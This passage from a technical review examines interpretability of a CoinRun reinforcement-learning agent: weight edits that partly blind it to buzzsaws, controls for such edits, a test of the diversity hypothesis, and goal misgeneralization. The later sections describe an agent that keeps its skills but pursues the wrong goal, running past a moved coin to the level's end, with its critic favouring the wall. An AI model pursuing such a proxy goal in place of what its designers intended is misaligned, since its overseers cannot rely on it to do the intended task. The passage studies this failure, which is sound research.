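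Subtracting the original agent's 0.37% from both figures gives a measure of how much of full blindness the edit achieved:

$$\frac{12.76-0.37}{32.20-0.37} = \frac{12.39}{31.83} \approx 39\%$$

The standard error is a little over 1 percentage point. This does not mean that the edited agent misses 39% of buzzsaws. It may miss some completely and detect the rest perfectly, or it may detect nearly all of them but react too late. A level can also contain several buzzsaws, and an agent can only die once, so the failure rate does not rise in proportion to the danger of each buzzsaw. If deaths on buzzsaws occur independently at a constant average rate per level, the probability of surviving them falls exponentially with that rate. Comparing the rates instead of the percentages gives

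$$\frac{\ln(1-0.1276)-\ln(1-0.0037)}{\ln(1-0.3220)-\ln(1-0.0037)} \approx 35\%$$

Either way, the agent keeps more than half of its ability to avoid buzzsaws.

Early deaths also affect the other categories. With invisible buzzsaws, the original agent died on enemies in only 10 levels, compared with 28 in the ordinary game, because many of its episodes ended at a buzzsaw before it met the enemies further on, not because it had become better at avoiding them. The same effect could hide a little damage caused by the buzzsaw edit, since 13% of the edited agent's levels ended early.

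Hilton and colleagues do not report testing the edited agent in the game with invisible buzzsaws. If the edit only removes the ability to detect buzzsaws, the edited agent should die on them in about 32% of levels there, as the unedited agent does. A higher figure would mean that the edit had damaged something else, such as the timing of jumps. They also report no test with invisible enemies, so we can't tell how close the other edit came to making the agent fully blind to them.

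### Redundancy

Hilton and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. One candidate is the activation-based component labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Other channels may also carry weaker signals, since a buzzsaw covers several pixels and the filters for terrain edges may respond to some of them.

A simple example shows how a second signal could leave an agent partly blind. Suppose that a unit in a later layer makes the agent avoid a buzzsaw whenever its output is positive, and that it computes

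$$\max(0,\ 2a + b - 0.5)$$

where *a* is the main buzzsaw channel and *b* is a weaker signal in another channel. The table compares the unit's output with and without *a*.

| Buzzsaw | *a* | *b* | Output before the edit | Output after deleting *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Partly hidden | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

Before the edit, the agent avoids both buzzsaws. Afterwards, it still avoids the clearly visible one but runs into the partly hidden one. Channel *a* contributes most of the output in both cases, so attribution would correctly identify it as the main buzzsaw channel, even though the agent can partly do without it.

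Hilton and colleagues tried to remove the other signals too by repeating the editing procedure, but could not get beyond about 50% of full blindness without affecting the agent's other abilities. At that level, the agent would die on buzzsaws in about 16% of levels. Shared channels would explain the limit. If *b* also detects platforms, deleting it makes the agent miss platforms as well as buzzsaws. The researchers may also have stopped too early, since they describe the attempt as brief.

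Redundancy matters when trying to remove an ability completely. The edited agent still avoids many of the buzzsaws it would hit if they were invisible, so the 34-fold increase in deaths doesn't prove that it has lost its buzzsaw detector.

### Would removing any direction do the same?

An intervention can hurt a network just by disturbing it, so Elazar and colleagues compared each edit with removing the same number of random directions. Projecting out 264 directions to remove coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so most of the damage was specific to part of speech. The comparison was much less convincing for grammatical relations between words, where the edit removed 738 directions. Accuracy was 7.1% after the targeted edit and 12.3% after the random one.

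Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found large edits even less reliable. In two of the experiments, the random removal did more damage than the targeted one. The original method trains a classifier, projects out the directions it uses, trains another classifier on what is left, and continues until no classifier succeeds. By then it has removed hundreds of directions, along with a lot of unrelated information.

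Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got clearer results with mean projection, which removes just one direction for each class. This direction is the difference between the class's average activation and the average for all other classes.

| Property removed | Directions removed by mean projection | Accuracy after mean projection | Accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
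| Fine-grained parts of speech | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

The unedited model scored 94.1%, so removing a few random directions had almost no effect. The CoinRun edit removes a similar share of dimensions, one of 32 (about 3%), compared with 12 to 45 of 768 (about 2% to 6%) in this version of BERT. By analogy, removing a random direction from layer 2b would probably do little harm, but BERT is a very different network and Hilton and colleagues do not report this control.

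A random direction would also be a weak control. It spreads over many channels, so projecting it out leaves each channel with about 97% of its own activity on average, while the blindness edits delete almost an entire channel. A fairer control would delete each of the other channels in turn and count the deaths by cause. If none of these deletions increased buzzsaw deaths nearly as much as the buzzsaw edit, the case for the buzzsaw component would be much stronger.

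The two published edits provide a small version of this control. Removing the enemy component left deaths on buzzsaws at 0.36%, and removing the buzzsaw component left deaths on left-moving enemies at 0.16%. If deleting any active channel made the agent worse at the game overall, each edit should have increased both kinds of death. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the edits removed specific abilities, though it compares only two components.

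Elazar and colleagues also checked whether an edit had removed only the intended property. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the layers that follow the edit. If accuracy recovered, the missing property was enough to explain the loss. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the edit had removed other useful information too. A CoinRun version could supply the buzzsaws' positions as an extra channel. But retraining might also teach the later layers to make better use of the remaining signals, so a full recovery would not prove that the edit had been precise.

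### Activations outside the normal range

Negative inputs to layer 3a could cause a further problem, because they may trigger parts of the network that are inactive in ordinary play. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a small network where this happens. It has two classes of input, A and B, and chooses A when the total output of three ReLUs is positive. One of these ReLUs computes

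$$\max(0,\ h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

and outputs zero for every natural input of either class. To turn a B into an A, an experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B input (0, 0, 1, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now chooses A, as the experimenter expected, but only because the normally silent ReLU outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. With zero in place of the negative entry, it would have stayed silent. The experiment appears to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognizes A while using a route that no natural A ever uses.

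The vector (5, 2.56, −1.92) from the projection example carries the same risk. If a filter in layer 3a has a negative weight on the third channel, that channel can normally only lower the filter's output, but after the edit it would raise it. Nearly one-hot components keep such negative values small. Deleting the channel would avoid them and should blind the agent about as well, so comparing the two edits would be an easy check.

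Deletion can still produce unnatural activations. Grant and colleagues prove that mixing coordinates from different natural activations can produce an unnatural combination, even when each coordinate is ordinary on its own. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. A buzzsaw in CoinRun probably activates several channels together, and deleting one leaves a combination that may never occur in play. The agent might then die because the later layers respond strangely to this combination, rather than because they lack information about the buzzsaw.

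Such changes are harmless if the following layers ignore them, and Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range and testing it in many contexts, because an edit that seems harmless in one context can change behaviour in another. Hilton and colleagues tested on 10,000 generated levels, which meets the second recommendation well. The separation between deaths on buzzsaws and deaths on enemies also makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, although it does not rule out disruption only near buzzsaws.

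### From the value estimate to the agent's actions

The researchers chose the components by their contributions to the value estimate, but whether the agent dies depends on its policy. The network might have used different channels to predict success and to steer, although its shared layers made this unlikely. The increase in deaths is therefore evidence that the policy also depends on these components, which value attribution alone could not establish.

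For the same reason, the death counts do not test the value attributions. A negative attribution to a buzzsaw implies that removing the buzzsaw component should usually raise the network's value estimate. Comparing the original and edited networks' estimates on the same frames would test this directly. One could also check whether the edited agent's estimates are too high. It completes only about 87% of levels, so an average estimate close to the original would not reflect its worse performance.

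Removing a component tests whether behaviour depends on it. A complementary method, activation patching, copies activations from one input into the processing of another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this as a test of whether the information is sufficient to produce a behaviour. In CoinRun, a researcher could render the same moment with and without a buzzsaw, then copy only the buzzsaw component from the first frame's activations into the second's. If the agent became more likely to jump over the empty ground, the component would be enough to trigger avoidance. Hilton and colleagues report no such test. It would be useful because redundancy is less of an obstacle to it than to removal: a signal can be sufficient even when others could replace it.

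The published edits cover only two components, both for hazards. Deaths are a convenient measure for these because they can be counted separately for each hazard. Testing the coin component would require a different measure. In ordinary levels, an agent that ignored the coin could still run into it by continuing to the right.

### Making the agent better

Both edits made the agent worse. Hilton and colleagues ask whether editing could also improve an agent, and leave the question open. The same mathematics allows a component to be strengthened instead of removed, by using

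$$M_\beta = I + \beta\,\frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

in place of *P*. Setting β to −1 gives the blindness edit, 0 leaves the network unchanged, and 0.5 makes the component one and a half times as strong. A stronger buzzsaw signal might help the agent avoid buzzsaws that it only partly detects. It might also make the agent react to objects that merely resemble buzzsaws, such as the crouching character that the network once mistook for one.

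Hiding the buzzsaws raised the agent's failure rate by almost 32 percentage points, while even a perfect edit could lower it by only 0.73 points. A test on 10,000 levels could still detect an edit that halved deaths on buzzsaws, since there would be about 18 deaths instead of 37, a difference of roughly 2.5 standard errors.

Such edits cannot fix every failure. When an enemy completely hides a buzzsaw, for example, the frame contains no trace of the buzzsaw for a component to amplify.

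## Controlled comparison: training on fewer levels

The weight edits tested what two components do in one agent, but they don't explain why the agent has components for buzzsaws and enemies. Hilton and colleagues found interpretable components only in agents trained on many randomized levels. They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is diverse enough at that level of abstraction. To test it, they trained agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels.

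### The argument for each direction

The "only if" direction is the claim that interpretable features won't arise without diversity. Hilton and colleagues expect people to understand a feature only if it is fairly general, such as "buzzsaw" rather than "the third screen of level 62". An agent that always plays the same few levels can get the full reward by memorizing them, so its training doesn't favour features that would also work on other levels.

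The "if" direction says that diversity produces interpretable features. Hilton and colleagues admit that this can't hold strictly, because a feature also has to be relevant to the task. An agent could see different clouds in every level and still not learn a cloud detector if clouds never affected the reward. They still expect it to hold very often, because they think a lack of diversity is usually what limits generalization.

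This exception makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If some varied part of a game gets no detector, a defender can say that it was irrelevant or did not vary enough. Hilton and colleagues also have no precise definition of "interpretable feature" or "level of abstraction", and list both as open questions. They add that measuring the diversity of CoinRun's graphics or rules would require a distribution over a wider class of games. Layout diversity is easier to control, by changing the number of training levels.

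### Why objects, and why layer 2b

CoinRun randomizes only the layout of its levels, so the hypothesis predicts interpretable features for objects and their locations, which layer 2b contains. The game has only a handful of low-level visual patterns, which the early layers seem to detect mostly through memorized arrangements of colours. Its high-level rules are also few and fixed, and the later layers seem to mix combinations of objects in ways that are hard to decipher.

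Hilton and colleagues formed the hypothesis after seeing these layers, so the match is not a successful prediction. A simpler explanation is that layer 2b might be the best place to look for objects however much the levels vary, because each of its activations depends on an area large enough for an object and some of its surroundings.

Randomizing something else from level to level, such as gravity and the speed of enemies, would help to decide between these explanations. If the hypothesis is right, features in the later layers should become clearer. Hilton and colleagues tried randomizing the sprites, but this did not fix their failed feature visualizations. They suggest that diversity may have to be judged relative to what the task requires.

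### Seven sizes of training set

For each of seven training-set sizes, Hilton and colleagues trained two agents and tested them on 10,000 draws from their training levels and 10,000 from unseen levels. Two researchers then independently rated eight components of each agent on how consistently the component focused on the same objects and whether its value attributions made sense. Background objects, for example, should not affect the value.

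| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (agents A, B) | Agent A: raters 1, 2 | Agent B: raters 1, 2 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8%, 64.1% | 52.5%, 8.75% | 15%, 3.75% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.0%, 67.6% | 22.5%, 8.75% | 13.75%, 6.25% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.9%, 73.5% | 11.25%, 10% | 15%, 21.25% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 89.9%, 90.4% | 45%, 26.25% | 23.75%, 45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5%, 97.4% | 90%, 56.25% | 53.75%, 72.5% | 68% |
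| 30,000 | 98.7%, 98.9% | 75%, 90% | 90%, 83.75% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3%, 99.4% | 91.25%, 70% | 96.25%, 77.5% | 84% |

Hilton and colleagues describe each rating as the percentage of features that are interpretable, but a rating of 52.5% would mean that 4.2 of eight components were interpretable. All the ratings are multiples of 1.25%, or one eightieth, so the raters probably scored each component out of ten.

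All 14 agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so training performance doesn't reveal the differences in the table. Cobbe and colleagues found a more extreme case in their Procgen work, where they trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels and ended the episode whenever the agent failed. In most games the agents became good at the first several levels, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed they had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

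A completion rate of 62% to 64% is also less impressive than it looks, because agents can often reach the coin without using what is on the screen. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) reports that a program choosing actions uniformly at random in the easy setting of Procgen's CoinRun scored 3.28 out of 10 on unseen levels, reaching the coin in about a third of them. Agents trained on 200 levels, for a fairly short time, scored 5.72. When they always took their most probable action instead of sampling from their action probabilities, they scored 3.57, which was indistinguishable from random play. Cobbe and colleagues' agents trained on blanked-out images reached the coin in about half of all levels. These results come from a different version of the game, but they suggest that Hilton and colleagues' 100-level agents may have been only moderately better on new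 levels than an agent that can't see the screen.

### What the 100-level agent learned

In the 100-level agent, the value estimate rises smoothly over an episode, which Hilton and colleagues take as a sign that the network has memorized how many steps are left in each level. If an agent is certain to reach the coin, only the discount keeps the value below 1, so the correct value rises steadily as the coin gets closer. The curve has no dips for hazards because an agent that has memorized the level survives them all. A buzzsaw lowers the expected reward on an unfamiliar level until the agent clears it, but on a memorized level it adds nothing to what the network can already predict from recognizing the place. Background objects help the network recognize places, and the 100-level agent's components did focus on them.

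At about 100 steps per level, 100 levels contain about 10,000 moments for the network to tell apart. With 100,000 levels there are about 10 million, far more than the network could plausibly memorize one by one with its roughly 360,000 weights.

The value function may be especially prone to memorization. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared agents whose policy and value function share features with agents that have separate features for each. They measured how much information the features carried about which training level the agent was in. Across the Procgen games, separating the features raised this information by 35% for the value function and lowered it by 20% for the policy. They argue that values are inherently more specific to a level than good actions are. In CoinRun, for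 instance, jumping over a buzzsaw is good in any level, but the chance of reaching the coin also depends on what comes after the buzzsaw.

This matters because Hilton and colleagues used value attributions both to find the components and to rate them. The low ratings may therefore reflect how the 100-level agents estimate value more than how they choose actions. Such an agent could have a good buzzsaw detector that affects its jumps but hardly affects its value estimate. Repeating the analysis with attributions to the actions would show whether these agents have such detectors.

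### How reliable are the ratings?

Hilton and colleagues call the rating process subjective and noisy, and describe the results as "primarily illustrative". One researcher rated a 100-level agent at 52.5%, and the other rated it at 8.75%. Without the higher rating, the average for 100 levels would be 9% instead of 20%, and the apparent drop between 100 and 300 levels would disappear. Across all 14 agents, the two researchers' ratings differ by 17 percentage points on average.

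The two researchers' ratings still have a correlation of about 0.83, but nearly all of this agreement comes from the difference between small and large training sets. When they rated two agents trained on the same number of levels, they agreed on which was more interpretable in only four of the seven cases, about as often as expected by chance. The ratings are too noisy to detect small differences, but both researchers clearly gave higher ratings to agents trained on more levels.

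They may have done so partly because they could guess the number of levels. Nobody told them how many levels an agent had trained on, but they saw a graph of its value estimate, and a smooth graph suggests a small training set. A researcher who expected the hypothesis to be true might have rated such an agent's components more harshly without meaning to.

Hilton and colleagues also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which can make a chance pattern look like a trend. Chance is not a good explanation here, though. Averaged over the two researchers, all six agents trained on 1,000 levels or fewer have lower ratings than all six trained on 10,000 or more. If the ratings had nothing to do with the number of levels, the probability of this would be

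$$\frac{1}{\binom{12}{6}} = \frac{1}{924}$$

This is only a rough guide, because the grouping was chosen after seeing the data. It also does not account for bias from the raters' expectations, which could lower the ratings of all the agents with small training sets.

The criteria also partly presuppose the result. Suppose a component consistently detects one background object, and the network uses it to recognize a level. A rater could fully understand this component but would have to mark it down because background objects should not affect the value. The ratings therefore measure whether the agent relies on sensible features as well as whether people can understand them, and an agent that memorizes levels will rely on the wrong features almost by definition.

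New raters could avoid most of these problems by scoring the two criteria separately, without seeing the value graphs. They would not need to train agents, because Hilton and colleagues released the weights of the ones they used. Outside raters have already judged the internal features of Procgen agents. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, hired 15 people to watch clips that a network had grouped by the similarity of its features. Their average agreement with statements about the groups' interpretability was mostly above 4 on a five-point scale. However, the network had an added module that encourages distinct groups, and the raters did not compare agents trained on few levels with agents trained on many.

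### Diversity or generalization?

Hilton and colleagues think diversity leads to interpretable features by improving generalization. Their experiment can't separate the effects of diversity and generalization, because agents trained on more levels also did better on unseen ones. Comparing two agents trained on the same number of levels doesn't help much, because their completion rates on unseen levels never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points. The agent that completed more unseen levels got the higher average rating in three of the seven comparisons.

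Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, completion of unseen levels rose from about 63% to 74%, but the average interpretability rating did not improve. Agents can evidently generalize to some extent without features that the raters found interpretable. The ratings rose sharply only when the agents could complete most unseen levels.

A better test would keep the number of levels at 1,000 and improve generalization another way, such as by randomly distorting the images during training. If the agent then completed more unseen levels and its components became easier to interpret, this would support generalization as the cause. If only its completion rate improved, the variety of levels might affect interpretability directly, rather than through generalization.

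### Later evidence

No replication of the CoinRun experiment appears to have been published as of October 2026. The closest controlled test concerns image classifiers. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) trained networks to recognize two properties of an image, such as shape and colour, while withholding some combinations of the two. Each property has *n* possible values, which gives *n*² combinations, and each value appears in only *k* of them during training. This let the researchers vary the diversity of the images separately from their number.

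More images of the same combinations hardly helped. Even with four times as much data, accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones. Training on more combinations did help, and it also changed the networks' features. Uselis and colleagues measured how well the activations for a combination could be written as a sum of one vector for each property:

$$u_{\text{red square}} \approx u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{square}}$$

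They report the quality of this approximation as *R*², which is 1 for a perfect fit, and describe three phases.

| Share of combinations seen in training | Features | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | A simple classifier reads the properties with less than 80% accuracy | At chance |
| 25% to 75% | The classifier reads them perfectly, and additive structure begins to appear | 60% to 80% |
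| Over 75% | Strongly additive, with *R*² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

Additive features make generalization easy. A network that has never seen a red circle can get the right activations for one by adding those for a red square and a blue circle, then subtracting those for a blue square. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the features are perfectly additive and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent, a linear classifier trained on two combinations per value can generalize to all the others.

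These results support the idea that diversity changes a network's features, and that more data without more diversity does not have the same effect. They also show that how much diversity is enough depends on both the criterion and the property. The properties became readable long before the features became strongly additive. With three values per property and two combinations per value, accuracy fell by only 3% for orientation in one dataset, but by about 78% for handwritten digits in another. However, these networks learned from labelled images of single objects, and nobody rated whether their features were interpretable, which matters because an additive feature can still be hard for a person to name.

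*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) found a similar effect on accuracy. Networks trained on less diverse images were more accurate on familiar combinations and less accurate on new ones. The CoinRun agents show a slight version of this effect, completing 99.97% of their training levels when trained on 100 levels and about 99.5% when trained on 100,000.

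An older paper, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), offers some support for the link between interpretability and robustness. It found that units with higher scores on an interpretability index responded more stably when noise was added to the images. But stability under noise is a much weaker property than generalization to new levels, and comparing units does not test the effect of more diverse training.

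None of this work predicts how many levels an agent needs, which Hilton and colleagues also list as an open question. The answer may depend on what varies between the levels. In *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a theoretical study of agents that learn several skills, diversity is a yes-or-no condition: the skills must differ enough to make a certain matrix invertible. A similar condition applies to the earlier example of a value estimate that depends on a coin and a wall. If *n* frames contain both objects and the rest contain neither, the two weights are determined only if this matrix is invertible:

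$$\begin{pmatrix} n & n \\ n & n \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is *n*² − *n*² = 0 for any *n*. Adding *m* frames with a wall but no coin changes the bottom right entry to *n* + *m* and the determinant to *nm*, so in principle one such frame is enough to tell the coin and the wall apart. The CoinRun generator always puts the coin next to a wall at the end of the level, so 100,000 of its levels are no better than 100 for this purpose.

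## Distribution shift: what happens when the coin is moved

In every ordinary CoinRun level, the coin sits beside the wall at the far right, so an agent can earn the full reward by heading for the coin, heading for the wall, or just moving right. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) moved the coin to tell these possibilities apart. Their paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is an earlier version of the *Goal Misgeneralization* paper.

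### Running past the coin

The agent was trained on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million time steps, then tested on new levels with the coin at a random position within reach. It still avoided hazards and headed for the far end, but it generally ignored the coin. Sometimes it ran into the coin by accident, and otherwise it continued to the end of the level.

This agent had a larger network than the one in the 2020 study, with residual connections, and was trained on the Procgen version of the game. The team therefore also tested the model published by Hilton and colleagues on the altered levels. That model behaved the same way, even though its value attributions to the coin had been positive on ordinary levels.

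An agent that ignores the coin can still collect it often, because many coins lie on the way to the right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 altered levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. If both played 50,000 levels, the gap of 3.63 points has a standard error of about 0.31, so it is not due to chance. But the gap doesn't show that the agent was pursuing the coin, since an agent that avoids enemies and lava survives to bump into more coins. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues examined, the agent jumped against the right wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

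Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found a neater way to rule out any attraction to the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, they replicated the experiment and then made the moved coin invisible. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent's average reward was nearly the same as with a visible coin. If seeing the coin had helped the agent reach it, hiding the coin should have lowered the reward.

### A capable agent with the wrong goal

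This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. CoinRun's reward was correct throughout, since the agent earned it only for taking the coin. But the training levels gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level.

The definitions are based on behaviour. Koch and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does, and they do not assume that the network represents the goal. Shah and colleagues don't assume an internal representation either, but they require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further training would be enough for it to do the task well. Otherwise, the agent has failed through lack of ability rather than by acquiring a new goal, as when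 it gets stuck because its picture has been turned upside down.

CoinRun probably meets this condition. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent for 100,000 more time steps on altered levels, a two-thousandth of its original training, and it then collected the coin in 71.70% of them. A proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI supplied the reward for this training, in place of the true reward. It compared images from 50 altered levels with the original training data and produced two guesses at the reward, roughly "get the coin" and "go to the right". The agent that reached 71.70% trained on the first guess, which a person had to choose. An agent that maximized the average of the two guesses, which required no human choice, reached 65.42%. Outsiders can't inspect the algorithm, but the speed of the improvement suggests that the original agent already had most of the skills it needed.

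In a later version of their work, Koch and colleagues try to measure the difference between a wrong goal and a lack of ability. They compare two explanations of a path through a grid, one in which an agent is heading for some square and one in which a device reacts mechanically to the cell in front of it. The calculation gives the "agent" explanation a probability of 0.9999 for a path that leads reliably to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for a path that wanders at random until it meets a memorized route. They generated these paths by rule, without training agents, and concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The evidence that the CoinRun agent has a goal still comes from watching it play.

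### The attributions on altered levels

The behaviour raised a question about the 2020 study, because the value function might still have responded positively to the moved coin while the policy ignored it. To check this, the team applied the study's tools to the altered levels.

When the coin was moved, it mostly lost its positive attribution. On ordinary levels, one component had clearly corresponded to coins. When the team recomputed the components from altered levels, coins appeared in the dataset examples of several, alongside buzzsaws in some and coloured ground in others. No component seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive, since the network was evidently sensitive to the coin in some way.

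They also plotted the value estimate over one altered episode. It may have risen slightly when the coin appeared, but it rose much more when the far wall came into view. One episode can't establish how typical this is, but it motivated the larger test described below.

### Hilton's objections

Hilton replied in a comment that he had no doubt the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. His objections were about the attributions.

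The first was that more than the coin's position had changed. The published model was trained on the original game, while the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the velocity squares. The network may have treated whatever scenery appeared in their place as a velocity. This could have affected the coin component in particular, since it also responds to one of the squares. Hilton pointed out that the study's supplementary material includes weights and interfaces for both versions, so the researchers could have compared them.

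He also noted that the team had used the altered levels both to choose the components and to compute the attributions. If moved coins still had some attribution, but less than before, a factorization with few components might have used them for features with larger attributions. The old coin direction could then have still been in the network but missing from the display.

Finally, a lower attribution has two possible causes. For a component that consists of one channel, the attribution at a position is the activation *a* multiplied by *g*, the average gradient along the path from the baseline. Writing *a*′ and *g*′ for the values on an altered level, the change is

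$$a'g'-ag=(a'-a)\,\frac{g+g'}{2}+(g'-g)\,\frac{a+a'}{2}$$

The first term comes from the layers up to 2b, which may respond less to a coin in unfamiliar surroundings. The second comes from the layers after 2b, which may give the same response less weight. Hilton expected both effects to contribute. If *a* falls from 2 to 1 and *g* from 0.02 to 0.01, the attribution falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and each term accounts for half of the drop.

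He proposed choosing the components on ordinary levels and then computing their attributions on altered ones. A researcher would keep the old matrix *H*, project the new attributions onto it, and look at the coin component wherever the game has placed a coin. Recording *a* and *g* separately would also answer his last question.

| Old coin component at a moved coin | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
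| Active, with positive attribution | The new factorization missed it |
| Active, with almost no attribution | The later layers give it less weight away from the wall |
| Hardly active | The early layers respond to the coin only in its usual surroundings |

A researcher could control for the difference between versions by moving the coin in the original game and leaving the velocity squares in place. This would be easy to do because the weights are public, but nobody appears to have published the result as of October 2026. Until someone does, the fact that the coin component disappears from the display is weak evidence that the network stopped detecting coins.

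### What the critic responds to

Koch and colleagues ran a more direct test that needs no components. They took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and compared the average value estimates of their own agent's critic. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

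This rules out a large effect of the coin on the average estimate, but not a small one. If one stage had 100 images with a coin and 100 without, and the estimates in each group had a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ±0.028. In the 2020 model, the false coin beside a wall raised the value by 0.03, which such a comparison could easily miss. Erasing the coin from a frame and running the network on both versions would detect much smaller effects, because everything else would stay the same.

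The researchers then looked for the features that raised the value at the end of a level. They computed the gradient of the value with respect to each pixel, averaged it over the three colours, and blurred it into a heatmap. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Enemies and buzzsaws also lit up occasionally, but sometimes with the wrong sign, so the researchers considered only the strength of the gradient. They warn that the coin might still matter somewhat, because the maps alone show only that the wall appears more important.

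Even that comparison needs care, because plain gradients can miss an object that the value depends on. A wall also covers more of the picture than a coin, so it can dominate a blurred map without having a stronger effect per pixel. Comparing value estimates gives better evidence, and the maps mainly help explain the result.

### The actor and the critic disagree

If the critic predicts success near the end wall, one might expect the policy to seek out the wall. Koch and colleagues tested this with an end wall that the character could walk through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin would have been in training. A policy aiming for the highest estimate would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times that it reached it. With 114 successes in 114 trials, the 95% lower bound on the true rate is

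$$0.05^{1/114}\approx 0.974$$

The researchers conclude that the critic had learned to favour the wall while the actor had learned to move right, which they call "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

Training explains the disagreement. The critic predicts reward, and in every training level a nearby end wall meant that reward was a few steps away. The policy does not use this prediction to choose actions. It had learned that moving right at the end of a level brings the reward, and no training level had given it a reason to stop at the wall or shown it what lay beyond. So even a perfect account of the critic could lead to a wrong prediction of where the agent will go.

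Value attributions are therefore a poor guide to why the agent runs past the coin. It would be more relevant to attribute the agent's preference for moving right over left on altered levels where the coin is behind the character.

### Moving the coin during training

The obvious remedy is to move the coin in some of the training levels. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin at a random position 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the time, then tested them on levels where its position was always random. The more often the coin had moved in training, the less often the agent ran past it to the end of the level. One reader of their graph noted that moving the coin 2% of the time cut these failures to about a third.

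So little variation puts very little reward at stake. Using the figure from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent that ignores the coin misses about 41% of moved coins. If 2% of training episodes have a moved coin, ignoring it costs

$$0.02 \times 0.41 \approx 0.8\%$$

of the possible reward, and less than that if some of the misses are deaths that a coin-seeking agent would also suffer. On the other hand, 200 million time steps at about 100 steps per episode make 2 million episodes, of which 40,000 would have a moved coin. The share is small, but the agent has plenty of chances to learn from it.

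The same reader noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as the share of moved coins rose. He wondered whether a few levels with moved coins teach an agent that it has to do something harder than run to the right, but not yet how to do it well. The published frequencies don't show whether he is right, because agents that turn back for coins may also spend longer among enemies.

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin moved and found that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level, even though most of the test positions lay outside the training range. It may help that the game always draws the character in the centre of the picture, so a coin a few steps to the right looks much the same in the middle of a level as it does near the end. Once the coin and the wall sometimes appear apart in training,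 a policy that steers by the coin has little more to learn about the rest of the level.

The kind of variety therefore matters for the diversity hypothesis, because a little variation in the coin's position had an effect that 100,000 different layouts did not. Neither study reports factorizing the retrained agents' activations, so it is unknown whether the change gave them a coin component that works in any surroundings or taught their later layers to use an existing one differently.

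### From attributions to goals

None of this proves that the positive attributions to the coin in the 2020 study were wrong. An accurate attribution on ordinary levels can coexist with everything that happened on the altered ones. Suppose that the coin channel has activation *c*, the end-wall channel has activation *w*, and together they add this much to the value, in arbitrary units:

$$f(c,w)=\min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ c+2w-1)\big)$$

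A network can compute this function with two ReLUs. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sum inside the brackets is 3α − 1, and *f* rises only while α is between ⅓ and ⅔. Its gradient there is (1, 2), so integrated gradients attributes ⅓ to the coin and ⅔ to the wall.

| In the picture | *c*, *w* | Added to the value | Attribution to coin | Attribution to wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
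| Coin beside the end wall | 1, 1 | 1 | +⅓ | +⅔ |
| Coin in the middle of a level | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End wall without a coin | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

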